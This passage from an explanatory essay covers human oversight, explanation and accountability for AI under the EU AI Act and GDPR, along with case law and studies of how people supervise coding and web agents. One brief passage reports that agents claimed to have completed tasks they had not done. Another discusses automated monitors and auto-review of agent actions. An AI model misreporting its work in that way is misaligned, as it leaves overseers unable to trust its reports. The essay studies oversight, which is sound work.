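| 14(4)(d) | Ability to ignore, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system | Causal power and self-control |
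| 14(4)(e) | Ability to intervene or stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control |
| 26(2) | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Epistemic access and causal power |
| 26(5) | Monitoring by the deployer, and suspension of a system that may present a serious enough risk | Epistemic access and causal power |
| 26(6) | Storage of the system's logs for at least six months | Epistemic access |

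The table has no separate row for fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law regulates people's actions much more than their motives, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to take oversight seriously. A bank could therefore train its clerks, give them authority and still pay them by the number of files they close. A court might hold that such a bank fails to provide the "necessary support", but the text doesn't mention incentives.

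Article 14(4)(b) is unusual in naming one psychological bias. Sterz and colleagues find this out of place, because exhaustion, lack of motivation and other biases can also ruin oversight. Being aware of a risk may not be enough to counter it. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were warned in writing that the model could lead them to discriminate, but its advice still influenced them.

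Sterz and colleagues also object that Article 14(4) does not mention the system's input, although an overseer may need to understand it. The clerk with the letter about the car loan does, for example, because the error is in the data. Other articles partly fill this gap. The instructions must describe the input data "when appropriate", and deployers that control the data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative, though representative data can still contain one applicant's outdated debt.

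A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the duty in Article 26(5) to monitor its AI system, but it must still assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act.

Most of these rules require that a person be able to intervene, but not that she act in every case. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14(5) generally requires two competent people to each confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. The Act therefore requires people in the loop for this use, while Article 14 allows them to be on the loop for credit scoring, able to intervene without having to confirm each decision.

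### Does the Act require explanations?

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, argued that the draft Act neither required explanation techniques nor banned opaque models. They also noted that the techniques had technical limitations and were still being intensively researched. While the Act was still a draft, some other researchers thought that it would force companies to replace opaque models with transparent ones, and others thought that explanation methods might be enough.

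The final text supports them. None of the three articles explicitly requires explanation techniques or prohibits opaque models. The instructions must describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 14(4)(c), people must be able to interpret the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The words "for example" and "available" make it hard to read this as a duty to supply one particular tool.

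Suppose one bank uses an opaque model and shows its clerks no explanations, but lets them overrule it. The model's instructions give its accuracy, its error rates for different groups, and the fact that 20% of past customers with scores near 52 failed to repay. They also include a warning that the model does badly with people who have just become self-employed. A second bank shows its clerks a SHAP chart for every applicant but has no figures on accuracy. The first bank has a good case that it complies with Article 13. The second clearly breaks it, because the duty to state a system's accuracy is not qualified by "where applicable".

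On the opposing reading, the Act implicitly requires explanation methods. Supporters of this reading can point out that Article 13(1) makes transparency compulsory for every high-risk system, whatever the instructions leave out. They can also cite Article 13(3)(d), which requires the instructions to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. This seems to imply that such measures exist. If a model is too complex for anyone to interpret its output without help, the provider would have to simplify the model or add an explanation.

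The disagreement is largely about the word "interpret". In a narrow sense, the clerk interprets a 52 correctly if he knows what chance of repayment it represents. In a broader sense, he must also know why the applicant got it. Article 13 doesn't define the word, and requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency that lets providers and deployers meet their obligations. The narrow sense may be enough for a clerk who can check documents and overrule the score. It is less likely to be enough for a radiologist whose tool reports an 80% probability of bleeding without showing where. She might have to search the whole scan under time pressure, so highlighting the suspicious area could be necessary for effective oversight.

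The Act is therefore best read as requiring a result, which is that people can use the output properly and intervene when something goes wrong. On this reading, explanations are required if a system can't meet that standard without them. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, supports this reading. It says that explainability techniques contribute to transparent operation under Article 13(1), and connects them to the rules on what the instructions must contain. That makes them a useful way to comply, but not necessarily the only one. Article 86 gives some people affected by AI decisions a separate right to an explanation, but that right belongs to the applicant and doesn't determine what the clerk needs.

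Lawyers and computer scientists also tend to mean different things by transparency, a difference called the "transparency gap". Work on explainable AI often treats an accurate account of the model as the goal, whereas the Act treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as appropriate use and oversight. A developer could raise an explanation's fidelity from 80% to 95% and get no closer to compliance if the clerks still couldn't tell when to overrule the score. The law will also never adopt technical definitions unchanged, because courts have to apply them to disputes their inventors did not anticipate. Researchers can ask what a legal duty is for before they choose a method to satisfy it.

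*Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* (Almada, 2023) describes a similar disagreement about how to respond to opacity. Some scholars and policymakers want technical solutions, such as models that explain how a system reaches a decision, while others doubt the value of such explanations and look for other mechanisms. The AI Act allows both approaches, but it doesn't specify how much testing or record-keeping would make up for a missing explanation.

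### Can oversight rules do harm?

After examining 41 policies, Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a rule requiring effective oversight might leave people worse protected than no rule at all. In Green's view, human overseers often can't do what these policies require, so the policies give officials a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt faulty systems. They also let software companies and public agencies avoid accountability, since there is always a person who was supposed to catch the error.

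For example, a welfare office wants to buy software that flags possible fraud, but its lawyers worry about false accusations. The lawyers agree once the office promises that a caseworker will review every flag. The caseworker has three minutes for each flag and confirms nearly all of them. If the lawyers would otherwise have stopped the purchase, the promise of oversight has caused harm. If the office would have bought the software anyway and used it without review, the caseworker may have prevented a few false accusations. Green's argument is strongest in the first situation, but it is hard to know how common that is.

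Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification democratically before the agency could adopt the system. The welfare office would therefore have to test its caseworkers before buying the software, and would probably find that three minutes is too short.

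Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed but warn against rejecting oversight altogether. They cite cases in which operators did identify a system's errors, and research on what makes this more likely. They think critics and supporters both need a clear idea of what makes oversight effective. Their argument is a reasonable reply to anyone who would abandon human oversight, but Green proposes keeping it and asking for evidence first. A definition of effective oversight would help an agency design its tests, but the agency would still need to run them.

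Gaube and colleagues share more of Green's concern. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and turn individual overseers into scapegoats, and they propose making oversight one part of a larger system of risk management. The AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't lawfully excuse an inaccurate model by promising human oversight.

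Whether the Act avoids the problem in practice depends largely on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the caseworker has completed a training course and has a button for rejecting flags. An experiment could plant 50 false flags among the real ones. If she rejected only five, the office would pass the checklist even though its oversight failed. But authorities would have to decide how many false flags she should catch, because Article 14 doesn't set a number.

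Articles 13, 14 and 26 contain no equivalent of democratic approval, which also suits government better than business. Citizens have a claim to decide how a welfare office treats them, but few people would expect a public vote on every bank's credit model. The demand for evidence applies equally well to government and business.

### When the rules apply

In 2026 the EU postponed these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the regulation was signed on 8 July, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July.

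The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start date of the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moves the start date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The rules therefore apply to the bank from December 2027 and probably to the head-scan software from August 2028.

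The amendment does not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26, but it may narrow their scope. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already provide equal or better protection. In those cases it may limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act, including those on transparency and oversight.

The high-risk rules are more lenient for older systems. If a private bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A software company may keep selling the unchanged model to other banks after that date. This gives companies a reason to launch systems early and alter them little. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

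The amendment also weakens a general duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Now they have to take measures that support its development, but they do not have to guarantee that any particular person reaches a given level. Article 26(2) is still stricter, because it requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training.

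The delay was partly due to the late European technical standards, which are meant to translate the Act's general requirements, including the one on human oversight, into specific instructions for providers. When Sterz and colleagues wrote in 2024, work on the standards was at an early stage and had produced only a few general guidelines. In July 2026 the amending regulation still cited late standards and guidance as a reason to move the dates, and it instructed the Commission to have support in place in time.

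A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. But a court can still examine whether people can oversee the system effectively, and Sterz and colleagues warn that a standard based on the loose list in Article 14(4) might not satisfy the court. For example, if the standard required only an explanation beside each score, a bank could follow it exactly and still lose in court because its clerks had no time to read the explanations.

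## Does an explanation make anyone accountable?

The HumanE AI roadmap treats "explainable and accountable" almost as a single property of an AI system, although accountability needs at least two parties and a system can be explainable by itself. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

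Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but the definition also fits a bank. The bank is the actor, and the forum could be a court, a data protection authority or an ombudsman, who investigates complaints. A credit model can't be the actor, because nobody can oblige it to justify its conduct and it can't face consequences. Some consequence has to be possible for the bank, or it is merely volunteering information, but the consequence doesn't have to be a fine. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, yet they often secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career.

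Bovens calls open information a very important prerequisite for accountability, but not enough on its own, because no particular forum has to examine what an organisation discloses. A bank could publish its whole scoring method on its website and still not have to answer any questions about it.

### Explanation without accountability, and the reverse

The loan applicant could understand her refusal completely even if nobody had to justify it to her. Suppose the bank uses a published points table, which shows her that her car loan lowered her score from 64, enough for approval, to 52. She paid the loan off in April. The clerk agrees that the entry is out of date but has no power to change it. His manager has the power but no duty to consider complaints, and no court or ombudsman in this imaginary country will hear the case.

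In a neighbouring country, a bank uses a neural network that nobody can interpret. The law there makes the bank strictly liable for any refusal in which it used wrong data, so it must pay compensation even if it took every reasonable care. The applicant presents the letter about her car loan to a tribunal, and the bank's log shows that it used the old figure. The tribunal orders the bank to pay her and reconsider, although neither side ever learns why the network produced a 52.

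Strict liability alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because a bank that only pays has not justified anything. But the tribunal could also make the bank defend its decision to use the network. The bank could cite error rates and test results as reasons for that decision without explaining how the network arrived at a score.

*Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) describes two welfare systems that show a similar contrast. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt compared welfare records with people's annual tax data to find overpayments. This method is easy to explain, but it produced wrong debts, and people who could not disprove a debt had to pay it. The government had to return the money after the Federal Court ruled the system unlawful in 2019. SyRI was a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud, and the government did not reveal how it worked. A Dutch court ruled against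 SyRI in 2020, partly because of this secrecy. The court could hold the government to account without first understanding the model.

### What an explanation adds

An explanation can provide some of the evidence a forum needs. If the dispute is over an outdated debt, a log is enough. If the applicant suspects that the model marked her down for her nationality, the tribunal has to find out what influenced the score. A faithful explanation could show this, and so could a test with two applications that differ only in nationality. The tribunal would be wise to run the test even if the bank supplies an explanation, because a bank under investigation has a motive to choose the explanation method that makes its model look best.

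An explanation also gives the applicant grounds for a complaint. Once she knows that the car loan counted against her, she can point out that she has paid it off. She could also argue that a loan for a car she needs for work shouldn't count so heavily. Without reasons, she can say only that the result seems wrong.

Explanations are less important for deciding whom to hold responsible. A credit agency, a software company, the bank's risk team and the clerk may all have contributed to one refusal. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold responsible the organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each person according to what they did. Courts often choose the organisation because then they don't have to work out who did what. The applicant can therefore get redress from the bank even if nobody traces the mistake to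 a person. But to discipline somebody fairly, the bank needs to know what that person did and could have known.

### Blaming the nearest human

People often assign blame before anyone has established those facts. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

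One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose instead of lowering it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The pilots also couldn't feel through their own controls what the other was doing.

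Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this pattern. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A bank could reason in the same way. If its procedures require a clerk to review every score, it can blame any wrongful refusal on the clerk's review, even if it gave him two minutes per file.

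The same thing began to happen in 2018, after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down shortly before the crash, might face charges. Two months later, investigators reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off while the software was driving.

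Elish does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. The argument rests on a few famous accidents and how the American press covered them, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the blame fell on the manufacturer and its software, not on the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. A wrongful loan refusal is more like these overdoses than like a plane crash, because it is discovered slowly, if at all. The delay may keep the press from blaming the clerk, but it won't stop his manager from doing so.

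#### Humanwashing

The clerk can also be useful to the bank before anything goes wrong, because mentioning a human can make an AI system look good. Wilson and colleagues call such language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They trace part of the problem to two meanings of "loop". A friend who keeps you in the loop only keeps you informed, whereas an engineer's control loop lets an operator change what a machine does. A clerk who receives a copy of every refusal is in the loop only in the first sense, but customers may assume that he can stop a refusal.

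A person who is only nominally in the loop can therefore help a company by reassuring regulators and customers when it introduces a system and by taking the blame when the system fails. Green's criticism of oversight policies covers both effects. But Wilson and colleagues base their argument on how people use the phrase and on earlier research, and they have not measured how many companies do this. They propose surveys and fieldwork to find out how often people who are supposedly in the loop override the AI, a figure that a regulator could already ask a bank to provide.

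### Would explanations protect the clerk?

Explanations could help the clerk catch an error, or defend himself afterwards. If the screen gave him a false reason for a refusal and he relied on it, he could show that the bank had misled him.

But an explanation could also make the clerk's position worse. A clerk who saw only the number 52 can say he had no way of knowing what was wrong. If the screen also mentioned an open car loan, the bank can ask why he didn't compare it with the letter in the file. He has lost that excuse, although he may have no more time or authority than before.

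Elish's cases include both informed and uninformed operators. The Therac-25 technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and they escaped blame. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators knew that something was wrong, but no instrument showed them directly how much cooling water they had. They drew the wrong conclusion and shut off the emergency pumps, and the press blamed them. Elish argues that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover but that the system left them poorly placed to act on it. They took much of the blame too. Neither ignorance nor information reliably protected operators from blame. The three accidents differ in too many other ways to show what an explanation would have changed.

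Whether an explanation protects the clerk probably depends on what he can do with it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, discriminatory advice influenced bankers despite a written warning, yet a bank could cite such a warning as proof that it had told its staff about the problem. If the clerk has time to read the explanation and can overrule the score without a penalty, the explanation makes it fairer to hold him responsible. Otherwise, it exposes him to more blame without giving him more control. Anyone investigating a wrongful refusal should therefore ask who set the clerk's daily quota before asking why he missed the error.

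Many experts believe that people can't oversee an AI system properly without explanations. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, 77% of a panel of 30 disagreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Several said that without explanations, human overseers would rubber-stamp the AI's output, and one warned of "a dangerous illusion of control". The panel was a selected group, and its members were not asked who should take the blame. Explanations can also create an illusion of control, and the article advises companies to avoid "explainability theater".

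### What the applicant can demand

European law gives the applicant some rights, which depend partly on what the clerk does. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, she has a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. Even then, she must be able to give her point of view, contest the result and have a person step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

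Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. A bank therefore has a legal reason to employ the clerk, because it may no longer have to explain the model's logic if he really makes the decision. The applicant can still ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15 whether or not a clerk took part, so Wilson and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the whole right of access applies only to fully automated decisions. The copy might be all she needs to discover the outdated debt.

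#### When the score is the decision

The case of the German credit agency SCHUFA shows how two companies can each avoid explaining a refusal. A lender turned down a woman's loan application after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender in this position usually can't explain the score either, because it doesn't have the details.

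The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The duty to explain therefore falls on the credit agency, which knows how it produced the score.

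The ruling concerns a score that one company passes to another. If the bank calculates the 52 itself and the clerk nearly always follows it, the same reasoning seems to apply because the score still determines the outcome, but the Court of Justice did not have to decide that question.

#### What counts as an explanation

A later case dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

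An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given a woman meaningful information about how it had scored her. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She went to court again, and an expert appointed by the second court said that she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert said she should also receive a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

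The Court of Justice took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that a company must explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company cannot refuse to explain because its model is complex. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling the woman in the case how far different data would have changed the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

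The words "actually applied" in effect legally require fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match how the model reached its result. A plausible explanation based on the applicant's income would not meet that requirement if the model had used her postcode instead. But the judges did not say how to measure fidelity, and a counterfactual can be true and still mislead her about what to do next.

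A company can't refuse to explain merely by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The applicant may still never see the formula, so she must rely on the authority or court to check what the company tells her. The Dun & Bradstreet case shows why that check matters. The company's first account did not match the refusal, and it was of little use to the woman until somebody could challenge it.

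The Court of Justice also explained that people need reasons because their right to contest a decision can't fully protect them if they don't understand the decision first. Few people would fight over a phone contract for as long as this case took. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in the woman's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, after which the case went back to the court in Vienna.

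#### Decisions in which a person takes part

The EU AI Act covers many of the cases that the GDPR leaves out. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system even if an employee made the final decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

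A bank could therefore no longer avoid explaining its decisions by adding a clerk to the process. The duty to describe the system's role might also expose humanwashing. If the clerk had followed the score in 99 out of 100 cases, the bank would arguably have to say so to answer honestly.

It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Act became generally applicable, and Article 86 is not in the part that the EU postponed. But the postponed part includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The applicant could argue that she already has the right because Annex III lists the kind of system her bank uses. The more cautious reading is that Article 86 won't help her until December 2027.

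| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions covered** | Solely automated ones with significant effects | The same | Those based on most Annex III systems, including ones a person makes |
| **What the person can demand** | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | A person to step in, a hearing for her views and a way to contest the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
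| **Who must provide it** | The company that made the automated decision, which may be the credit agency | The same company | The deployer, such as the bank |
| **Who can ask** | The person whose data the company used | The same person | The person affected by the decision |
| **Trade secrets** | An authority or court sees them and decides what to disclose | No separate rule | Paragraph 1 does not mention them |
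| **Applies yet?** | Yes, since 2018 | Yes, since 2018 | Formally since August 2026, but probably without effect for credit until December 2027 |

#### Who pays

None of these explanations compensates the applicant for a loan she should have had. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for breaches of data protection law, but a bank can make a bad prediction without breaking that law. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with claims for damage caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

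According to Wilson and colleagues, citizens' groups had complained that the withdrawn proposal protected commercial secrets better than claimants, who would still have found it very hard to prove that an AI system caused their loss. The proposal also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies another reason to say they had a human in the loop. The withdrawal removed that incentive, but the problem of proof remains. An applicant who sues over an opaque model may have to show that it caused her loss, and a faithful explanation would be valuable evidence.

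### Does a human in the loop need accountability?

Accountability and having a human in the loop, in the causal sense, are logically independent. If no refusal takes effect without the clerk's signature, he is in the loop, even in a country where neither he nor the bank answers to anyone. Hiring him doesn't create a court that will hear the applicant, or oblige the bank to justify itself. A company can also be accountable for a process with no human in the loop, as SCHUFA is for the scores its computers produce.

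Accountability can improve what the person in the loop does. Bovens points out that organisations often change their behaviour because they expect a forum to judge them. If the bank knows that an ombudsman will ask how long its clerks spend on each file and how often they overrule the score, it has a reason to give them more than two minutes and let them disagree with the model. A bank that answers to nobody might do the same out of conscience, but the applicant could not insist on it.

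## What happens to explanation and oversight when AI agents act on their own?

The 2019 HumanE AI plan described a person and an AI system working through a problem together, with time for each to question the other. People have less opportunity to work this way with an AI agent. Given a goal, the agent makes a plan, runs programs, searches the web or sends messages, and uses each result to choose its next step. It may have finished 300 steps by the time a person checks on it an hour later.

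If she needs 20 seconds to judge each step, approving all 300 takes her 100 minutes, longer than the agent took to do the work. Explanations might help her judge the steps, but at 100 words each they add 30,000 words, or about two hours of reading.

### How closely people supervise agents

The best usage data come from two companies that sell coding agents, so the data mostly describe programmers. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to require permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

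Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Users can see from a plan where the work is heading and compare that with what they wanted, whereas a single command is harder to judge and is soon followed by another.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands and became the default for many users in August 2026. The testers' own files were not at risk, so people may be more careful with real projects. Still, the decline during a session fits Bainbridge's 1983 point that even motivated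 people cannot keep watch for long.

Three other publications show how people divide their attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describe the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent.

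| What the developers measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which newer users let Claude Code run without approving anything | About 20% | Anthropic |
| The same for users with 750 sessions behind them | Over 40% | Anthropic |
| Stretches of work that users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic |
| Actions by customers' agents that seem to involve a person in some way | At most 73% | Anthropic |
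| Interruptions for approval in a typical 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI | 720 with manual approval, 3 with an automated reviewer | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex users who ran five or more agents at once during one week | 28.6% at OpenAI | Johnston and colleagues |
| Codex users who never ran more than one at a time that week | About two-thirds outside OpenAI, 10.7% inside | Johnston and colleagues |

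As people gain experience with agents, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, they move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Anthropic interprets the interruptions as active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. Human involvement falls as tasks get harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Someone running five agents can hardly watch them all, so they depend on what they can learn afterwards.

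### Reading what an agent did

Agents usually leave a trace, a record of their steps and the stated reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how well users can check the trace of a web-browsing agent. In one task, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although only two had been.

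People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before. The display in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) also saved time, letting people find key elements of a trace 38% faster. Longer accounts may not help, since *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research in which wordy reasoning made people perform worse and misjudge how well they had done.

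A trace can also hide the choices that mattered most. An agent asked to book "the cheapest flight" may assume the traveller has no suitcase without saying so. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automated monitors can find such unreported assumptions and the evidence a user needs to check them.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* takes the opposite approach by keeping people involved throughout. The 2026 paper describes a spreadsheet agent that divides its work into steps users can inspect and change. In a test with 16 people, participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. This is close to the partnership the HumanE AI drafters wanted. It suits tasks where someone would be present anyway, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that works overnight.

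### Setting limits beforehand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people do much of their oversight before the agent starts and after it finishes. The person who delegates the work writes down the conditions under which the agent may act, tests them, and revises them after inspecting the results. The researchers call this document a "normative agenda" and divide its content into four kinds.

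Suppose the owner of an online kitchen shop lets an agent answer complaints and pay refunds of up to 100 euros.

| Content | What the owner might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Settle complaints about faulty goods quickly and fairly |
| Boundaries | Refund up to 100 euros, and never change a customer's bank details |
| Considerations | Treat polite and angry customers alike |
| Triggers for calling a person | Any injury, a photo that looks altered, or refunds above 2,000 euros in one day |

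Before the agent handles real complaints, the owner tests it on invented ones. In one, a customer has two broken 80-euro kettles, and the agent pays 80 euros twice. Each payment is below 100 euros, but the owner meant 100 euros per customer per month. Asking the agent to repeat its limit would not have revealed the misunderstanding, because it would have answered "100 euros", which is the right number. She rewrites the rule and runs the case again.

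She can also lower the limit to 50 euros and check whether the agent stops paying refunds of 60 euros. This tests for what Baum and colleagues call "tracking". A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

Some problems appear only after many decisions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages the email of a research-group leader. Each refusal of a meeting has a good reason, but over a week the agent mostly turns away students, who tend to ask at short notice. Similarly, the shop's owner might find that customers who write fluently get their money at once, while others have to send more photos. Every refund is within the limits, so she would notice the pattern only by comparing groups. She could then tell the agent that spelling mistakes are no reason for suspicion.

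The triggers in the table bring a person back while the agent is running, so this approach adds to real-time oversight and does not replace it.

#### Can people write good limits?

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or using an automated reviewer. A single simulated day leaves little time for the inspection and revision that Baum and colleagues rely on, but the result suggests that people's first drafts of such rules are poor. Approving actions as they came up did not solve the problem either, because participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

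The way people give instructions may be part of the difficulty. *Atlas* (2026) cites research in which people gave other humans a general aim but gave AI systems exhaustive scripts, because they trusted the systems less to work out what mattered. Baum and colleagues want the agenda to include reasons and exceptions, since no list of rules can cover every case.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. If the owner has approved 50 refunds in a row, for example, she may have stopped reading them.

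Baum and colleagues acknowledge that current systems do not meet their conditions. They conclude that if a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight, organisations should not use the agent until that oversight works. This is demanding, since many people already let agents run unattended.

### What has to be explainable

The shop owner needs to know whether the refund agent applies her limits correctly, which her test cases show, and why a particular payment fell within them. Neither requires an account of everything the model computed. For a single payment, a short record may be enough: "Refunded 80 euros for order 4417. The photo shows a cracked lid. This customer has had no other refund this month. The monthly limit is 100 euros." She can check each statement against the photo, the shop's accounts or her own rules.

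Baum and colleagues also require that people be able to read the records as a whole and that corrections reach the agent promptly. A system that produced a million correct justifications would fail the first requirement if nobody could read them all. The owner therefore needs totals and comparisons, such as the share of refunds just below the limit, as well as reasons for individual payments.

The figures should come from the payment system rather than the agent's report, because an explanation of why a refund was permitted is of little use if the refund never took place. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed.

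### Who has to answer for the agent

Under the AI Act, the shop is the deployer and the software company is the provider. Baum and colleagues assign moral responsibility between them according to what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who has to answer |
|---|---|
| The owner set sensible limits and inspected the results, but harm occurred anyway | The owner, without blame |
| The owner wrote careless limits or never looked at the records | The owner, who may also deserve blame |
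| The system could not represent the limits or did not follow them | The provider |

Both parties can be fully answerable for the same harm. In this account, answering for a harm means giving reasons to the people affected, and it doesn't settle who pays compensation.

The owner has to answer even for harm that she could not have foreseen, which may seem unfair. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that the owner had that opportunity when she chose her precautions, and that customers may ask her to explain them. This reply works as long as people don't confuse being answerable with being to blame. Elish's accident cases suggest that they often do, and a shopkeeper who signed two pages of limits is easier to blame than a distant software company. The records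 should therefore show whether the agent broke a limit or nobody had set one.

For high-risk systems, Baum and colleagues think writing the limits could be part of the deployer's oversight duties under the Act. However, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider, and it is still unclear whether setting detailed limits could count as such a modification. An agent that assesses loan applicants would be high-risk, but one that refunds kettles probably would not.

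### The ability to step in

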